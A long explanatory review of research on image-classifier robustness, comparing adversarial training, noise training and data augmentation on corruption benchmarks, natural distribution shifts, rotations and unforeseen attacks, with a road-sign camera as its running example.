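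JPEG compression complicates comparisons between ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, which leaves faint artefacts on top of every corruption, whereas the CIFAR-10-C files have no added compression. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. It classified 57% of the photographs correctly when they added the strongest Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files with the same noise, although people can barely see the difference between the two versions.

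Compression can change which kind of training looks better. In mild fog, the noise-trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one on uncompressed photographs (65.1% against 67.3%) but more accurate on compressed ones (62.9% against 61.3%). Ford and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one yet. But compression is unlikely to explain the very low accuracy in fog that Rusak and colleagues later found in such networks. In the thickest fog, compression lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ordinary network by 8 points, while the adversarially trained ResNet-152 was 44.5 points less accurate in fog than its ordinary counterpart (4.6% against 49.1%).

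Fog and contrast account for about half of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on ImageNet-C. Without those two corruptions, the average loss shrinks from about 10 points to 6.2 for ResNet-50 and 5.4 for ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that even with a suitable ℓ2 limit on the perturbations, which brought gains in all four groups of corruptions, accuracy under fog and contrast still fell.

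Testing the networks against attacks also can't identify the best limit, because the network that resists the largest attacks isn't the one that handles corruptions best. Kireev and colleagues chose their limits by trying several on the 15 test corruptions, and the extra corruptions led them to the same choices. An engineer who uses adversarial training because the noise is unknown therefore still needs examples of noise to decide how strong the attacks should be.

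### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same training helps against noise but hurts in fog. A picture is a sum of wave patterns, which range from broad ones that brighten one side and darken the other (low frequencies) to stripes one pixel wide (high frequencies). A *Fourier transform* calculates how strong each pattern is. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Many kinds of blur change or remove fine detail, while fog mainly changes the broad patterns.

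Reducing contrast also changes mostly the low frequencies of a picture. If a picture *x* has average brightness *m*, reducing its contrast to a fraction *a* turns it into *m* + *a*(*x* − *m*). The change is −(1 − *a*)(*x* − *m*), a faint negative of the picture, so it has the same mix of mostly low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs reduced to their high frequencies. People could hardly see anything in these pictures, but the networks still classified more than half of them correctly. Fine detail helps with classifying undamaged photographs, so ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on it, even though a little noise can destroy that detail.

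Adversarial training makes the network depend less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. Yin and colleagues measured this by adding wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images one at a time, each with a Euclidean length of 4. The ordinary network was very sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Networks trained adversarially or on Gaussian noise resisted high frequencies much better but did slightly worse at the lowest. With random noise of length 8 confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits both Tsuzuku and Sato and Yin and colleagues with this finding.

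The best evidence that frequency matters comes from an experiment without any attacks. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of a network that removes high frequencies from every picture, and then trained it in the ordinary way. The result resembled adversarial training:

| Training | Undamaged | Frosted-glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
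| Adversarial | 87.3% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 92.4% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% |

The filter gave higher average accuracy than adversarial training and reduced accuracy on undamaged pictures by less. If adversarial training helps mainly by making the model ignore fine detail, an engineer can get the same benefit more easily with a filter.

Frequency alone doesn't predict how a disturbance will affect a network, however. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but less accurate in both light and thick fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail because photographs contain little of it, but can't ignore the broad patterns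 that make up most of the picture.

Reduced contrast might also hurt adversarially trained networks for a simpler reason. If the red and white parts of a stop sign differ by 80 brightness steps and haze reduces the contrast to a tenth, the difference becomes 8 steps, no larger than the changes that training at 8/255 teaches a network to ignore. This would fit the results of Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 points at the mildest contrast severity and 30 at the highest. It can't be the whole reason, since the network with the filter wasn't adversarially trained and still lost 13 points under contrast.

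Yin and colleagues also found that attacks on the ordinary network produced perturbations spread across all frequencies, while attacks on the adversarially trained network produced mostly low-frequency ones. An engineer who looks at the perturbations could therefore get a hint that the adversarially trained network is weak against broad changes such as fog. The score under attack doesn't show this weakness, because it measures only how many images fail.

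In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether a preference for certain frequencies predicts robustness in general. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed in how they were trained. To measure a network's preference for low frequencies, they removed the high frequencies from photographs at four cut-offs and calculated what share of its normal accuracy the network kept. They measured the preference for high frequencies in the same way. They also recorded accuracy on several groups of tests, one of which combined ImageNet-C, a second set of corruptions and a collection of naturally difficult photographs.

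No single preference predicted performance across all the tests. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the others, so a pattern found among them may not hold for other networks. Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised to find that networks which did better when given only high frequencies tended to generalise better, which is evidence against the popular idea that relying on broad patterns makes a network more robust overall.

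This doesn't refute the narrower claim by Yin and colleagues that ignoring fine detail helps against some corruptions and hurts against others. Such gains and losses partly cancel out in a score averaged over many corruptions. Correlations across 48 networks also can't separate the effect of a frequency preference from the effects of other differences in their training, whereas the filter experiment changed little besides the frequency preference.

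Gavrikov and Keuper also found that accuracy under attack did not correlate with accuracy on most of the other tests, so a worst-case test of these 48 networks would have shown little about how they rank on damaged or unusual pictures. This may be partly because ordinary networks score so poorly under attack that the test can't separate them, as happened with the CIFAR-10 networks of Wang and colleagues.

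### Training on random noise instead

The average-case alternative to adversarial training is to add random noise to the training pictures. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on batches in which half the pictures had Gaussian noise and half were clean. They also tried learning which noise to add, using a small second network. This network generates noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and has a fixed total length, and it adjusts the shape of the noise distribution to cause as many errors as possible. The classifier then trains on that noise, and the two steps repeat.

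The generator searches for the worst noise distribution, as in distributionally robust optimisation, but it can't tailor the noise to the weaknesses of a particular picture. The learned noise is still much more damaging than Gaussian noise. The median Euclidean length needed to make the ordinary ResNet-50 fail was 16.2 for learned noise, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

The attack in this table can change each pixel by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a brightness step. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions because training on noise prepares a network for them directly.

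| Training of ResNet-50 | Undamaged | Under attack | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 18.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 28.6% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first of the four by 30 points on the worst-case test but last by 10 on ImageNet-C, so someone choosing a road-sign classifier by its resistance to attacks would have picked the worst one for these corruptions. Training on plain Gaussian noise improved results by 10 points on ImageNet-C and by nearly 5 on corruptions that contain no noise. Learning the worst noise distribution added less than 2 more points.

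Noise training can also reduce accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy at the highest contrast severity in CIFAR-10-C to 19.4%, compared with 55.3% for the adversarially trained network. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 was about as accurate as the ordinary one under contrast changes and only slightly less accurate in fog. They used clean images for half of each batch and continued training an existing network, whereas Ford and colleagues added noise to every image and trained from scratch.

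Kireev and colleagues got higher accuracy by adding noise to half the training pictures than by adding it to all of them. Accuracy was 85.0% rather than 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, and 55.2% rather than 46.7% on 100 ImageNet classes, where adding noise to every picture did slightly worse than ordinary training. The reason is that at σ = 0.05, nearly every noisy CIFAR-10 picture is about 2.8 away from the original, so a network trained only on noisy pictures is never trained on anything much closer. Its loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and rose when there was less noise.

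Kireev and colleagues trained a network against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.1, and it became more robust to corruptions whose typical length is about ten times as large. With every training picture attacked, it reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which is better than adding random noise to every picture but worse than adding noise to only half. Part of the lead from adding noise to half the pictures comes from the noise corruptions in the test. Adversarial training with a suitable limit on attack size is therefore a reasonable choice when the noise is unknown, although its main advantage over random noise is that it is less sensitive to the share of training pictures altered.

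Both methods do worse than training on a wide variety of altered images. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of transformations tuned by its inventors for accuracy on uncorrupted images. Even without the transformations that change brightness and contrast, it reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, including about 95% on both the fog and contrast corruptions. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, the best version of AugMix, a similar method, reached 88.6%. Adding a form of adversarial training based on perceptual distance instead of pixel changes raised this to 89.6%, so adversarial training can still help a little when the training images are already varied.

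Such results may partly depend on how closely the training images resemble the test images. Rusak and colleagues note that one AugMix transformation, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images similar to those damaged by JPEG compression. Whoever chooses the transformations or the corruptions is guessing what a camera will encounter.

Networks trained on far larger collections of images may need less adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues cite Radford and others (2021), who found that training on a very large set of captioned images substantially improves robustness, including to corruptions. But a public benchmark is less reliable for such networks, because its test images may be among their training data. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded networks trained on outside data for this reason. An engineer who wants to use such a network in a road-sign camera should test it on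 new images, preferably corrupted with the spray, haze and vibration that the camera will encounter.

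## Newly collected photographs: the 2020 ImageNet comparison

Corruption benchmarks reuse existing pictures, but a road-sign camera will take new pictures of other streets in other light, and nobody can write a formula for the difference. A difference between training and test pictures that comes from how people collected them is called a *natural distribution shift*. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to such shifts. They ran 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions and found that this robustness often carries over little or not at all.

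The paper lists 78 networks with ordinary training, 86 with some technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These counts leave out ten of the 204 networks.

### Seven tests with unaltered pictures

ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but all 78 ordinary networks do worse on the new one. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Two other sets consist of single video frames, 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,530 in YTBB-Robust.

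The same videos also provide two stricter tests. Each frame is grouped with up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people, and the network fails if it misclassifies any of them. These are also worst-case tests, but the perturbation set is a small group of real frames instead of a norm ball.

The seventh set, *ImageNet-A*, contains pictures, taken from Flickr and other websites, that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but among more accurate networks, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Pictures chosen because one network misclassified them may therefore be much easier for a slightly better one.

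### Effective robustness

Suppose network A is 80% accurate on the original pictures and 75% on the new ones, while network B falls from 90% to 76%. An engineer who expects pictures like the new ones should choose B. But B's higher score on them doesn't show that its training made it robust, because a network that is better in general will usually do better on new pictures too.

Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a trend line. They convert each accuracy *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), plot accuracy on the new pictures against accuracy on the original ones for the ordinary networks, and fit a straight line. The line gives the accuracy β(*x*) to expect on the new pictures from a network with an accuracy of *x* on the original ones. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy beyond that:

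$$\rho(f) \;=\; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)\;-\;\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

For example, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a Google network trained with 300 million extra images, is 88.3% accurate on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%. The network's effective robustness is therefore 1.1 points, so the extra images removed about an eighth of the predicted drop.

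A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both sets of pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the network's accuracy on the new pictures with the technique minus its accuracy on them without it.

The line fits ordinary networks very well. Its *r*², the share of the variation it explains, is 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. Accuracy on the old test set therefore ranks ordinary networks on re-collected photographs in almost exactly the right order, so a tester needs neither attacks nor random noise for this.

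### Results by type of training

The table compares versions of ResNet-50. The attack column averages four fairly mild attacks, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and ℓ2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Corrupted | Under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.8 |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 62.4% | 32.4% | about 60% | 0.5 |
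| Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) | 70.3% | 40.7% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| Four corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 22.9% | 0.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.1 |
| A billion Instagram pictures | 81.2% | 54.0% | 21.4% | 1.4 |

Small differences in the last column mean little. Four ResNet-50s with ordinary training scored between −0.8 and 0.3, so the adversarially trained network's 0.5 could easily be chance. The Instagram result is more credible because the other networks trained on those pictures also scored between about 1.0 and 1.7.

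Adversarially trained networks gained most when the test used neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so their predictions changed less from frame to frame than those of ordinary networks with the same accuracy. But they were less accurate to begin with, so the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored 8.5 points below the ordinary one on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 below on YTBB-Robust.

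Adversarially trained networks did better on ImageNet-R, a set outside the main seven that contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One such network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The size of the norm ball gave no reason to expect this gain on naturally collected pictures.

Networks trained on corruptions showed no consistent gains on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Some did better on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, where training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 points and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. It had an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with AugMix, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

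Only networks trained on more data gained effective robustness on several natural shifts, and their gains were uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. To test whether quantity alone matters, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and on as few as 125 of its classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the content of the extra images may matter more than their number.

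### Neither artificial test predicts the natural ones

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between effective robustness on artificial tests and effective robustness on natural ones, leaving out the ordinary networks. A correlation of 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
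|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Scores on the corruption benchmark predicted performance on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A almost as poorly as scores under attack did. So an engineer who drops worst-case testing because of these results can't simply replace it with simulated fog and blur.

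Attacks predicted robustness well only for the worst neighbouring frame. That test resembles an attack because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and a single error among them counts as a failure. A road-sign reader that combines its answers over 20 frames could tolerate one error, so the average over the frames would be a better measure for it.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) shows a similar mismatch in a comparison of training methods for vision transformers, a newer network design. Three methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. The evidence is limited because the ImageNet-C results for two of the three methods each come from a single training run.

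### Replies on behalf of adversarial training

One reply is that nobody designed adversarial training to cover a change of scene or camera. A photograph in ImageNetV2 isn't a perturbed copy of an older one, so there is no original image whose perturbation ball could contain it, and the inequality between worst-case error and error under noise doesn't apply. The video results support this reply, since adversarial training helped most where the natural change was small. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to stop research on attacks, which they call a genuine security problem. But if the reply is right, worst-case tests don't cover changes of scene or camera, and an engineer who uses them because the conditions of use are unknown can't rule those changes out.

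Adversarial training may even make a network depend more on the scene. Suppose a classifier can use a sign's shape, which scores +1 for "stop" and −1 for "yield", and its background, which scores +4 or −4. The background matches the sign in only 95% of the training pictures. An attack that shifts each score by 1 can cancel the shape's score, but it can only weaken the background's score from 4 to 3, or from −4 to −3. A network trained against that attack learns to rely on the background and will fail when a stop sign stands in an unusual place.

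Earlier work had described such a trade-off, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that it depends on the data. In the paper's analysis, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the background when the background was only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, they still helped if the true feature was easier to separate than the background. These results come from linear classifiers and synthetic data, so they don't establish how often this happens with photographs.

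The second reply, a fair one, is that few strong robust ImageNet networks existed in 2020. By a count of the published list, only 16 of the 204 networks were meant mainly to resist attacks, including three trained on Gaussian noise for randomised smoothing. The most accurate of the 16 scored 70.3% on ImageNet, well below an ordinary ResNet-50. The choice has since grown. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses the 24 ImageNet networks that ranked highest in February 2025 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack. They include large modern designs such as ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

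By 2020, one method, AdvProp, already avoided the usual loss of accuracy. It trains on clean and attacked pictures together. It raised EfficientNet-B6's accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% on ordinary pictures, from 63.4% to 68.7% on corrupted ones, and from 34.3% to 50.7% under attack. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose from 0.1 to 0.8, but ordinary ResNet-50s differ from one another by at least that much.

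The loss depends on the attack limit, as it did for corrupted images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the unaltered ImageNet photographs. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, 4.3% of the photographs were classified correctly only by the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 10.0% only by the ordinary one. With a limit of 3, the figures were 3.6% and 16.9%.

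When fine detail was removed from the pictures that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, the ordinary network classified up to 31.8% of them correctly, so fine detail had apparently caused those errors. However, any two networks would disagree on some pictures, even with the same training, so the 4.3% overstates what adversarial training contributes.

The third reply is that a correlation across many networks isn't a causal test. The networks differ in design, size and data as well as in robustness, and these differences could hide a real benefit or create a false one. For example, effective robustness on brightened pictures had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes scored −0.3 on ImageNetV2. Comparisons between versions of ResNet-50 come closer to an experiment, because the design stays nearly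 the same while the training changes. They also show no clear benefit on ImageNetV2 from adversarial training or from training on corrupted pictures.

### Attacks on pictures that have already shifted

A classifier can also face an attack and changed conditions at the same time. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked pictures that already differed from the original test set, for example by searching for the most damaging small perturbation of a foggy photograph. They tested 706 adversarially trained networks on 23 shifts, including newly collected sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet and the 15 standard corruptions. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and by 27 points on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. A worst-case score on clean test pictures therefore overstates even how well a classifier withstands attacks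 in use.

Li and colleagues add that the most robust networks lose the most, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% to 44.4% for their top CIFAR-10 network, which kept 63% of it, and from 43.3% to 25.3% for a much weaker network, which kept 58%.

For most shifts, accuracy under attack on the original pictures predicted accuracy under attack on the shifted ones, with an *r*² above 0.9. Fog, contrast and noise were among the exceptions. On ImageNet, ten more points of accuracy under attack on the original pictures came with only about one more point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues extended the trend lines to a hypothetical network with 100% accuracy under attack on the original pictures. Such a network would reach 66% under attack on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. These are long extrapolations, since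 their best CIFAR-10 network reached only 71% under attack on the original pictures.

An engineer who expects no attacker cares more about plain accuracy on the shifted pictures. This accuracy had no evident correlation with accuracy under attack on the original pictures for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, was 83.5% accurate on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures but 1.0% accurate under attack on the original ones. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training was 64.6% accurate on the shifted pictures and 49.4% accurate under attack on the originals. An engineer who chose between the two by a worst-case test would pick the ResNet-18 and lose almost 19 points of accuracy on the shifted pictures.

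### Web-scale data and larger networks

The networks that gained from extra data in 2020 were early examples of a trend toward larger training sets. Later networks learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, often with captions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. These networks include CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

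The paper's tests, which it calls attacks, change colours at random, cover pictures with geometric patterns, alter objects, or use ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of them searches for the worst case. The failure rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, averaged over these groups of tests. It was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a network ten times as large.

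Large networks usually also get more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together:

$$\text{failure rate (\%)} \;=\; 137.67 \;-\; 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) \;-\; 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

In this fit, training on ten times as much data lowers the failure rate by less than half a percentage point. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 network had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. The best SigLIP networks came close, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP networks did worse than their amount of training data would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of pictures and captions from the web.

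These results don't settle whether web-scale training adds effective robustness. More accurate networks tend to lose less accuracy on changed pictures anyway, and the failure rate doesn't correct for that. The failure rate also combines results on artificial changes with those on ImageNet-R, the only naturally collected set among the tests. A network trained on billions of web pictures has probably seen many paintings and sculptures like those in ImageNet-R, a problem Taori and colleagues had already raised for the Instagram networks.

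The road-sign engineer can avoid it by photographing signs in towns that supplied no training pictures. With 1,109 new photographs, the number of frames in the smaller video set, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to choose between two classifiers whose accuracies differ by ten points. But even if a classifier made no errors on the new photographs, the engineer could only conclude, by the rule of three, that its failure rate in those towns is below about 0.3%.

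## Rotations, rewordings and other changes outside the tested set

In a worst-case test, the tester doesn't have to guess how often each change occurs, but still has to specify which changes can occur, often without knowing. If the road-sign engineer allows every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, the test includes many speckle patterns that no sensor will produce and omits images from a camera that has slipped by ten degrees.

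### Norm balls and real situations

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to handle both even if nobody attacks it.

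Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers that claim to improve security and exempt work with other motives, but one of their points also applies to natural changes. People hardly notice when a picture moves sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures this is a large change in any ℓp norm. Enlarging the ℓp ball until it includes the shift doesn't help, because the ball then also includes pictures that look quite different from the original.

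They demonstrated the problem on the best MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Their attack changed only background pixels more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A ball large enough to contain these pictures would also contain pictures of other digits. They also tried drawing a straight line across the digit in a random direction. This requires no access to the network, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

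The same paper contains much of the case for the norm-ball test. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, had helped introduce the test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. Anyone can refute the claim that a classifier makes no error within 8/255 of a given photograph by producing a single picture, whereas "robust to weather" is too vague to refute that way. Gilmer and colleagues accept that measurable rules made follow-up research easier, but add that the best solutions essentially optimise the measure and seem not to carry over to other perturbations.

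The reply is a good argument for precise sets, but sets other than norm balls can also be precise. An engineer can state a limit on tilt in degrees as exactly as a limit on brightness.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested such a set. They rotate a picture by an angle θ and then shift it by *a* pixels horizontally and *b* vertically, so that the pixel at (*u*, *v*), measured from the centre, moves to

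$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}$$

They allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Because only three numbers vary, they could try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 in total. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets all 775 versions right. The table compares accuracy on this grid with accuracy after one random rotation and shift.

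| Data and training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random changes | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten changes | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
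| ImageNet, random changes | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten changes | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much worse. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks did better than the ordinary one on the grid test but 2.6 points worse under random changes.

Worst-case methods do much better when the set includes the changes the classifier will actually face. In the last row for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts of every training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet it beat training on single random changes by 20 points on the grid and by 4.6 points on random changes, without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. So even an engineer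 who cares only about average performance could gain from worst-case training if the camera's real problem is tilt.

Random testing is also far more effective here than it was for pixel noise, because a few draws cover much of a three-dimensional set, while a random step in 3,072 dimensions almost always misses the nearest error. The worst of ten random changes cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. A 200-step gradient attack, the standard tool for norm balls, left it at 62.7% because the attack gets stuck on the many minor peaks in the loss. A single random change lowered accuracy further, to 60.9%, so the gradient attack fails the check that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

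Even a set this simple relies on guesses. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black, though a tilted camera would record more of the street. When they trained a network with one way of filling the corners and tested it with another, its accuracy dropped significantly. The range of angles is also a guess, and a failure at 28 degrees is irrelevant if a loose mount never tips the camera by more than two degrees.

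### Why a bigger set can cost protection

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some simple cases, training a classifier against every proposed set of perturbations can't work.

Suppose stop signs and yield signs differ in two ways. One spot has a value of +1 on stop signs and −1 on yield signs. Thousands of faint, very noisy pixels are also slightly brighter on stop signs, averaging +η there and −η on yield signs. A classifier can tell the signs apart by the spot alone or by adding up the faint pixels.

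An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η can move every faint pixel from the average of one sign to that of the other, but it can hardly alter the spot. An ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, can flip the spot if the limit is 2. So a picture with the spot of a stop sign and the faint pixels of a yield sign could be a stop sign after the ℓ∞ attack or a yield sign after the ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce exactly the same pictures, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore average at most 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A classifier that uses only the spot would do well under the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the faint pixels would do well under the ℓ1 attack.

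On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, but the networks reached only about 50% accuracy against all three, partly because of gradient masking. The MNIST network in the table above shows a similar conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and rotations. But the theorem only shows that such conflicts can exist, and on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training slightly raised accuracy on the grid. The engineer therefore can't know without testing whether a wider set will weaken protection against the changes that actually occur.

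### Attacks withheld from the developer

Gilmer and colleagues suggested keeping some kinds of change out of training and using them only for the test, to imitate unforeseen changes. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark on this principle in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and have since revised it. A 2023 version is titled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*.

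The revised benchmark has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each starts from a visible effect such as snow, wood grain, pixelation or warping, and a gradient search adjusts the effect's settings within a limit. In the snow attack, for example, the search sets the brightness of every flake. Developers are not allowed to train on the attacks used in the test. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks. In a study, human viewers could still recognise the content at the strength used for this score.

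| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ attacks (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 attacks (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on ℓ∞ attacks (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, trained on ℓ∞ attacks (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
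| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The argument of Carlini and colleagues suggests using the norm ball to rule out classifiers. A buyer who did this would reject the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large, which fails on every picture inside the ball, and might keep the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks, though its UA2 is about half that of the ConvNeXt. The top network, DINOv2, also ranks well below four others under the ℓ∞ attack.

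However, training on norm balls helps with the withheld attacks when the design stays the same. It raised the UA2 of ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at least 20 points. The ranking reversals in the table come from comparing models with different designs and training data, as a buyer does.

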